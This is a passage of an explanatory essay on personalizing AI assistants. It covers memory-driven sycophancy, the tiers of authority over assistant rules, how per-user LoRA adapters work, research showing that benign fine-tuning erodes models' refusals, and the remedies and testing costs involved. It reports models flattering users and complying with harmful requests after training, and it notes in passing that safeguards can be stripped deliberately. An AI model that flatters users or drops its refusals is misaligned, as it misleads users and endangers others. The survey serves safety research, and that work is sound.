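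Part of the effect did not depend on information about the user. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more sycophantic when the researchers gave it invented conversations. The models differed considerably and the sample was only 38 people, so the overall direction of the effect is more informative than the individual percentages.

*PersistBench* (2026) tested 18 models on cases in which a stored memory could encourage the model to reinforce a user's bias. The median failure rate was 97%, compared with 53% in cases where a memory from one part of the user's life did not belong in the answer. The cases were designed to expose these failures, so the rates in ordinary conversation must be much lower. But a model that fails almost every hard case has no dependable defence against reinforcing a user's bias.

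Data about users' preferences can have a similar effect on the model everybody uses. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had been limiting sycophancy. It had also seen the memory feature worsen the problem in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

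A user's approval is poor evidence for loosening a limit, because even fifty good ratings can all reflect the same error. People who wear powered legs can prefer a setting that leaves them no room to recover from a stumble, though they can at least feel the leg. Someone who gets confident, agreeable advice about an investment may rate it highly and lose the money a year later.

### Who should set the outer bounds

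Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) proposed three tiers of authority in *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models to individuals*. National and international law sets restrictions that nobody can remove, such as a ban on producing illegal content. Organizations that provide the models can add their own restrictions and requirements. Individuals can then tailor the model within those limits. The scheme is meant to give people an assistant that reflects their values without letting each person decide what harm to others is acceptable.

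OpenAI's levels are similar, but they put a company where Kirk and colleagues put society. One objection is that users have little say over limits that govern much of what they read and do. A company also has its own interests, and one of the goals in OpenAI's 2025 text is to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany, a legal scholar, says that Anthropic's constitution contributes meaningfully to transparency, and notes that it openly gives the company's interests general precedence over those of users.

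The companies can reply that they publish these rules, so outsiders can criticize them, and that customers who dislike the rules can go elsewhere. In 2025, OpenAI also asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave. It found that they mostly agreed with the Spec, and it changed some parts where they disagreed. Another reply is that users should not have the final say on every rule. A biological weapon could harm people who have never used an assistant, so customers should not decide by vote what an assistant withholds.

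That last reply is convincing for root-level rules about weapons, but much less so for limits that mainly protect the user. An adult who asks for erotica or a direct opinion on a stock would bear most of the risk themselves, and the company's fear of bad publicity is a poor reason to refuse. Consultation helps only a little, because the company chooses the questions and decides which answers to adopt. When the FDA set the output cap for hearing aids, it had to publish a proposal, invite comments and explain why it rejected a gain limit. Companies could do something similar for their system-level and developer-level rules, and let adults appeal restrictions that protect only the user.

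### Compared with a clinician's window

A person can adjust an AI assistant only within limits that a company set for all users. A patient with a brain stimulator also adjusts a setting within limits, but a clinician chose those limits based on that patient's own responses.

The business that deploys an assistant comes closest to the clinician's position. A diabetes clinic that offers its patients an assistant could know who is pregnant and who has had severe low blood sugar, and could set different rules for each. Most businesses know far less about their customers. A bank or a shop usually writes one set of instructions for everyone, and ChatGPT users often deal directly with OpenAI, with no other business involved. The assistant may have a long record of a user's conversations, but it is not a professional with a duty to that user, and it relies mostly on the user's own account.

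Assistants also lack a measured outcome, and for most of their uses nobody has yet decided what to measure. A clinician who widens a stimulation window can observe the patient's movement, and a pump records glucose every few minutes. An assistant that gives blunter advice about a relationship or a diet rarely receives any information about what the person did next. With the patient's consent, the clinic could check weight, blood tests or missed appointments after it loosened a limit, and return to the earlier setting if these got worse.

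## What happens to safety when a model's weights are adapted to one user

Instructions and stored memories change an assistant's input, while training on one person's conversations changes the model itself and can weaken a refusal that neither the user nor the company meant to affect. The levels of authority that OpenAI and Anthropic publish are not stored in separate parts of the weights, so nobody can simply exclude the top levels from training.

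### How an adapter works

A language model consists largely of matrices, grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. Take a matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Full fine-tuning can change all 16.8 million of its entries. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the most common way to make an adapter, leaves W fixed and adds the product of two much thinner matrices. As Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, write it, the weights in use become

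W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here A has r rows and 4,096 columns, B has 4,096 rows and r columns, r is the rank, and α sets the strength of the adapter's effect. At rank 8, A and B have 32,768 entries each, so training adjusts 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W contains.

Matrix A condenses the 4,096 incoming numbers into eight, and matrix B turns those eight into a change in each of the 4,096 outgoing numbers. The adapter can therefore respond to only eight features of the input to the weight matrix it modifies. This limits what the adapter can learn, but training can pick any eight features.

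A company stores one copy of W for everybody and a small A and B for each user. When a request arrives, the server adds the product of that user's A and B to W. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, which makes an adapter easier to undo than a full fine-tune. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) applies this approach on the user's own device. It compares adapters trained separately for each user with adapters generated by a shared network, and neither kind alters the stored base weights. But every answer comes from the adapted weights, W′, so checking that the base model is unchanged reveals little about how the adapted model behaves.

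### What the user gains

*Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of personalizing Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. In the tasks below, the model predicted how a person would tag a film, categorize a news article, or rate a product in stars.

| Task | No personalization | Retrieved history in the prompt | Private adapter | Shared parts plus eight numbers |
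|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film tags (accuracy) | 47.0% | 55.2% | 61.9% | 64.5% |
| News categories (accuracy) | 78.3% | 81.7% | 80.1% | 82.2% |
| Star ratings (average error) | 0.221 | 0.216 | 0.181 | 0.152 |

Private adapters clearly beat retrieval on film tags and star ratings but did slightly worse on news. Each adapter held 4.19 million numbers, which is what 64 matrices like the one above would need at rank 8. That takes about 8.4 megabytes per user, or 8.4 terabytes for a million users.

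The last column shows the paper's method, LINEUP. It trains a bank of components on many people's data, picks a few for each request, and fits only eight numbers to the individual. It did best on every task tested, which suggests that much of what a personal adapter learns isn't specific to its user.

*Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (2026) reports that adapters capture a user's style well but confidently make up facts that aren't in the user's history. In *Latent Personal Memory* (2026), Das, Amballa and colleagues instead froze the model's weights and stored each user's history as a compact set of learned inputs. Their method was up to 8.8% more accurate than adapters on one test of personal memory and matched them on another with 120 times fewer trained parameters.

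So for many purposes, users lose little without a private adapter, which weakens the case for taking a risk to provide one.

### What ordinary training does to refusals

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an early study in which Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. Both models then gave more harmful responses on average, although nothing in the data encouraged harm.

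In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how little training it takes to weaken a model's safety. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and two versions of it that had first received extra safety training on Alpaca examples, then counted how often each model complied with harmful requests from a standard test.

| Starting model | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, adapter | 5,000 examples, adapter |
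|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| About 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |

The version with 256 extra safety examples had a perfect score of 0% before fine-tuning, but afterward it did worse than the model as released.

The adapter columns are the most relevant to personalization. With 100 examples, the adapter on the released model did no damage, but with 5,000 the model complied with nearly half of the harmful requests. Someone who has 14 exchanges a day with an assistant passes 100 in about a week and 5,000 in a year. A personal adapter could therefore pass a safety test when it is new and fail the same test a year later, even if the person uses it the same way throughout.

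That is an extrapolation, because Alpaca is general training data, not one person's history. The damage also varied between models. In the same test, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 7.3% of harmful requests before adaptation and only 9.1% after an adapter was trained on 5,000 examples. These models are also small, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether the largest ones are as fragile.

A personal history may be worse training data than Alpaca in one respect, because it is narrower. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026), which adapts small models to individuals' texts, notes that continued training on narrow text is a known cause of lost general ability, including instruction following, unless the developer mixes in general data. Adapters disturb existing behavior less than full fine-tuning, but they also learn less.

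People can also fine-tune a model to strip out its safeguards on purpose, often cheaply and with little loss of ability.

### Results that point the other way

Fine-tuning doesn't always make a model less safe. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, audited models that other people had fine-tuned and published, using 15 benchmarks totaling 12,538 prompts. Eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety than the official version. One of the eight was the raw model, which had no safety training, and excluding it reduces the average loss to about 3 points. One fine-tune scored 6 points higher than the official version. A group based on Qwen3-1.7B showed no average loss of safety but refused more harmless requests.

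*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) also found mixed effects from medical fine-tuning, which made one family of models consistently safer and three others less safe, with no significant benefit overall.

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for four models on five harmless datasets and tested them with 1,840 unsafe prompts. Safety generally got worse during the first one or two passes through the data and then recovered. Qwen-3-4B, which was unusually unsafe to begin with, went from 27% harmful responses to 8.5% after training on school mathematics.

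These results are hard to reconcile with a jump from 6% to 75%, but the experiments differ in the amount of data, the training method, the test and the judge. Together they suggest that benign fine-tuning can destroy a model's refusals, often does some damage, and sometimes helps. A company could not predict from the training data alone which outcome a given user would get.

### Unstable safety scores

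Safety tests of adapted models can give inconsistent results. Fraser and colleagues trained 150 checkpoints (saved versions) of two small models and gave each one 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, copies that differed only in their random seed, which controls details such as the order of the training examples, fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests, a gap of about 40 requests. Some of that gap may come from the randomness in how a model picks its words, since scores also changed when the researchers retested the same copy.

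The choice of benchmark also affects the result. In the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics looked safer than the original model on one benchmark and less safe on another. The method of judging replies can affect the result too. After training on multiple-choice questions, one model lost the ability to hold a conversation and answered dangerous requests with a single letter. Llama Guard, a program that classifies text as safe or unsafe, marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe.

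A company that retrains a user's adapter every month would use a new random seed each time. If last month's adapter passed a safety test, that result is evidence about the training method and the user's data, but only indirect evidence about the adapter now in use.

### Why harmless data does harm

Some researchers attribute the loss of safety to particular examples whose training signal conflicts with the model's safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by training on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict, which reduced the damage but did not prevent it. The released Llama model still complied with 52.7% of harmful requests, compared with 76.2% after training on random examples. A second way of ranking the examples gave 66.7%.

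They argue that the model still recognizes a harmful request but no longer responds to that recognition by refusing. In support, they copied the final layer's internal state from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9% of its preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because copying the last layer is close to copying the answer. Better evidence is that, after training on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought compliance with harmful requests back down to 0%, since ten examples could hardly teach a model from scratch what is dangerous.

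Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, describe the loss of safety as a return toward the raw model, meaning the model before safety training. Companies first train a model on an enormous amount of text and then use a much smaller amount to teach it caution, so further training tends to undo that caution. They found that examples with large gradients, which call for big changes to the weights, moved models toward the raw version. Those changes matched the direction back to the raw model only modestly, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.41.

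Wang and colleagues tracked a model's weights throughout training. They trained one copy to be safe and another to be harmful, then used the two directions to measure how the weights changed. As Qwen3-8B learned from 5,000 harmless examples, its weights drifted steadily in the harmful direction. At first the model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. Later the drift slowed, but the score dropped below 1.

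As a control, Fraser and colleagues trained a model on its own answers to the training questions. This did far less damage than training on human answers, so most of the damage comes from the new content rather than the act of training.

These accounts can all be partly true, but they imply different precautions. If Wang and colleagues are right about the sudden drop, a good safety score gives little warning of it, so a company should also track how far the weights have moved. The finding about self-written answers is the most awkward for personalization, because an adapter is useful only if it learns something the model would not have written anyway.

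### A cap outside the part that learns

An insulin pump can learn about its wearer without learning to ignore its cap, because the cap is a separate step:

delivered dose = the smaller of (calculated dose, cap)

The dose cannot exceed the cap, no matter how wrong the calculation is. The bounds on OpenAPS's automatic sensitivity adjustment work the same way. A cap that scales with a learned rate, as in the Omnipod 5, is less independent of the calculation.

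An adapted language model has no such step. It computes its answer from the combined weights W + (α/r)BA, so training that improves the fit to the user can change any behavior that depends on those weights, including the caution the developer trained into W.

Engineers could cap the size of the weight update BA, but that would not put a bound on the model's behavior. Limits on a powered leg's settings control its movement only loosely, and limits on a language model's weights control its behavior even more loosely. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, most of the drift did little visible harm, but a small further amount did a great deal.

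The loss of safety is also hard to notice. With an adapter trained on 5,000 examples, Llama-3.1-8B complied with seven times as many harmful requests as before, but its score on a broad knowledge test fell only from 68.6% to 65.3%. Its user would see a helpful assistant that had picked up their style, and no sign that it refused fewer harmful requests.

*Palette* (2026) proposes a method for deliberately loosening refusals, so that a model answers authorized requests in one field while still refusing unrelated harmful ones. This is widening in the sense used for insulin pumps. Drift during fine-tuning is different because it widens limits without anyone reviewing them.

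### Remedies during training

Researchers have proposed many defenses, but there is little basis for ranking them. In *SafeTuneBed*, Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025) looked at 24 defenses from a single year and found that over 60% had been tested on a combination of datasets that no other defense used.

A company can screen the training examples. Bach and colleagues kept only the 20% of examples in each batch whose gradients were closest to the middle of the range. Across a series of four training tasks, harmful compliance averaged 10.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 36.7% under ordinary training, and 18.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 44.2%. Screening took 51% more computing. A filter for offensive content would not replace it, because the examples that do the damage look harmless.

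For one user, the larger drawback may be losing data, since someone with 500 usable exchanges would have 100 left. The examples with large gradients are also those where the wanted answer differs most from the model's usual one, so they may be the most informative about the person. Bach and colleagues tested general tasks, where losing such examples hardly mattered.

Wang and colleagues give each training example a risk score based on how far it would push the weights in a harmful direction rather than a safe one. A company could then remove only the riskiest examples. It would first have to build the harmful and safe directions, but only once for each base model.

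Another approach is to constrain the update. SafeLoRA compares each adapter with the change that safety training originally made to the model, and adjusts the adapter where the two differ too much. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that the price varied greatly. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics:

| Version | Accuracy | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| SafeLoRA, chosen for accuracy | 67.8% | 3.2% |
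| SafeLoRA, chosen for safety | 49.7% | 2.5% |

The middle row shows a safety gain well worth the lost accuracy, while the last row gives up 18 points of accuracy for very little added safety. But for Qwen-3-8B trained on science questions, SafeLoRA made the model both less accurate and less safe. Older methods of limiting change also had uneven results. In tests by Bach and colleagues, one that penalizes changes to important weights roughly halved harmful compliance in Qwen2.5-7B but barely helped Llama.

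Adding safety examples seems to take the least effort. Guo and colleagues needed 10 safety examples to repair a model after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 after training on 5,000. Most other abilities held up, though one version lost more than 10 points on a reading test. They report a 0% rate of harmful responses after the repair, but that test used only harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether the model had also begun to refuse harmless ones. The repair also has to be repeated after every round of training, since the next round can undo it.

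### Remedies after training

A company can also restore refusals without more training. Researchers compare a model's internal state on harmful and harmless requests, and the average difference gives a "refusal direction". In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) take this direction from the original model and add it to the fine-tuned weights, mainly where harmful requests have the most effect. In a preliminary test of a simpler version on a medical model, one automated attack's success rate fell from 31% to 4%, while another's rose from 1.4% to 2.8%.

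Han and Takahashi turn such a correction into a small patch that fits every model fine-tuned from the same base. On the Llama group, it raised safety by about 8.5 points, more than fine-tuning had lowered it, with little change in other abilities. On the Qwen group, safety gains came with a larger increase in refusals of harmless requests. Han and Takahashi do not claim that the patch withstands an attacker who adapts to it.

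Other methods intervene while the model is writing. In *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, Gan, Li and Luo (2026) let a specialized model write a few words, then use its internal state to check whether the answer is becoming harmful. If it is, they push that state in a safer direction taken from a second model for the next 50 tokens. The share of insecure programs from a coding model fell from 18% to 14%, a difference of about 14 programs out of 351, so chance could account for some of it. A medical model that was already safe stayed safe. Answers took 1.3 times as long, compared with 2.8 and 7.0 times for two rival methods. Chhabra and colleagues object that steering a model this way tends to cause false refusals and needs careful tuning for each model, which would be a serious burden if every user had a different adapter.

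A filter outside the model is the closest thing to a pump's cap, because no amount of personal training changes it.

But a filter can only check the text it is given, so it may catch instructions for a weapon and miss an investment tip that should have come with a warning. Adapted models may also produce kinds of text the filter wasn't trained on, such as the single-letter answers that Llama Guard handled poorly. If the adapter and the model run on the user's computer, the user can switch the filter off.

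Fewer harmful answers also get past a filter when the model behind it is cautious. Suppose the filter misses 5% of harmful answers, whichever model wrote them. The released Llama model complied with 6.2% of harmful requests, so about 0.3% of all harmful requests would get a harmful answer past the filter. After adapter training on 5,000 examples, the filter would still block most harmful answers, but the figure would be 2.2%, about seven times as high.

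### Testing a million adapted models

To show that an adapted model fails on fewer than one in 1,000 harmful requests, a company would need about 3,000 independent tests without a failure, by the 3/n rule. The tests have to use different requests, because 3,000 rewordings of one request would reveal little about how the model handles other requests.

For a million users, that means 3 billion tests, or 36 billion a year if the company retrains every adapter monthly. If generating and grading an answer costs a tenth of a cent, each user's tests cost $3 a round, or $36 a year. A company could conceivably pay that, but grading errors are a bigger obstacle. If an automated judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, each adapter produces about 30 false alarms, and people would have about 30 million answers to check in every round.

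The standard also rejects good adapters. An adapter that fails on one request in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has a 22% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. The released Llama model, with no adapter, would fail about 186 of them.

A company could more realistically require that an adapter not make the model noticeably worse. Detecting a rise in failures from 5% to 7% takes about 800 tests, if the company accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing the rise. Testing a separate adapter for each of a million users would still take about 800 million tests.

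Detecting a collapse in safety takes far fewer test requests than proving that failures are rare. If a model complies with 45% of harmful requests, ten requests will expose at least one failure more than 99% of the time. With 50 requests, a company would expect about 3 failures from the released Llama model and 22 from the damaged one, a difference that is clear even with a noisy judge. The company could run this short test on every adapter after each round of training.

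Shared checks could cover much of the rest. As with adaptive medical devices, a company can test its adaptation method on a random sample of users. Checking 3,000 adapters with 3,000 requests each takes 9 million tests, about a 300th of the number needed to check every adapter. If all 3,000 passed, probably no more than about 0.1% of all adapters would fail the same tests. But that could still be 1,000 users out of a million, and the sample wouldn't identify them. People with unusual histories are most likely to be among them, so the company should test more of their adapters than a random sample would include.

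It could also rank all the adapters by how far they have drifted in the harmful direction, which requires no generated answers, and then fully test the worst 1%. That would take another 30 million tests. For suspicious cases, *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) offers a more thorough check in which an AI agent examines the training data, compares the model before and after fine-tuning, and rates the risk from 0 to 10. Patches and filters need full testing only once for each base model, plus a check that they still work on a sample of adapters.

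The design of the adapter can reduce the testing burden further. In LINEUP, only the eight numbers in a person's code are fitted to them, and a company could give each number a permitted range, like a setting on a pump. Testing every combination of highest and lowest values would mean 256 versions, or 768,000 tests, however many users there were. These tests could still miss the worst behavior, which might occur in the middle of the ranges. The software also picks four of 32 shared components for each request, which allows 35,960 different sets. Sui and colleagues measured accuracy but not refusals, so the safety of such a system is unknown, though an engineer could at least read its permitted ranges.

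When an adapter fails a check, the company can remove it and return the user to the shared model, with their instructions and memory intact. Most users would lose little while waiting for a better adapter, since private adapters scored only a few points higher than retrieved history on some tasks and lower on others.
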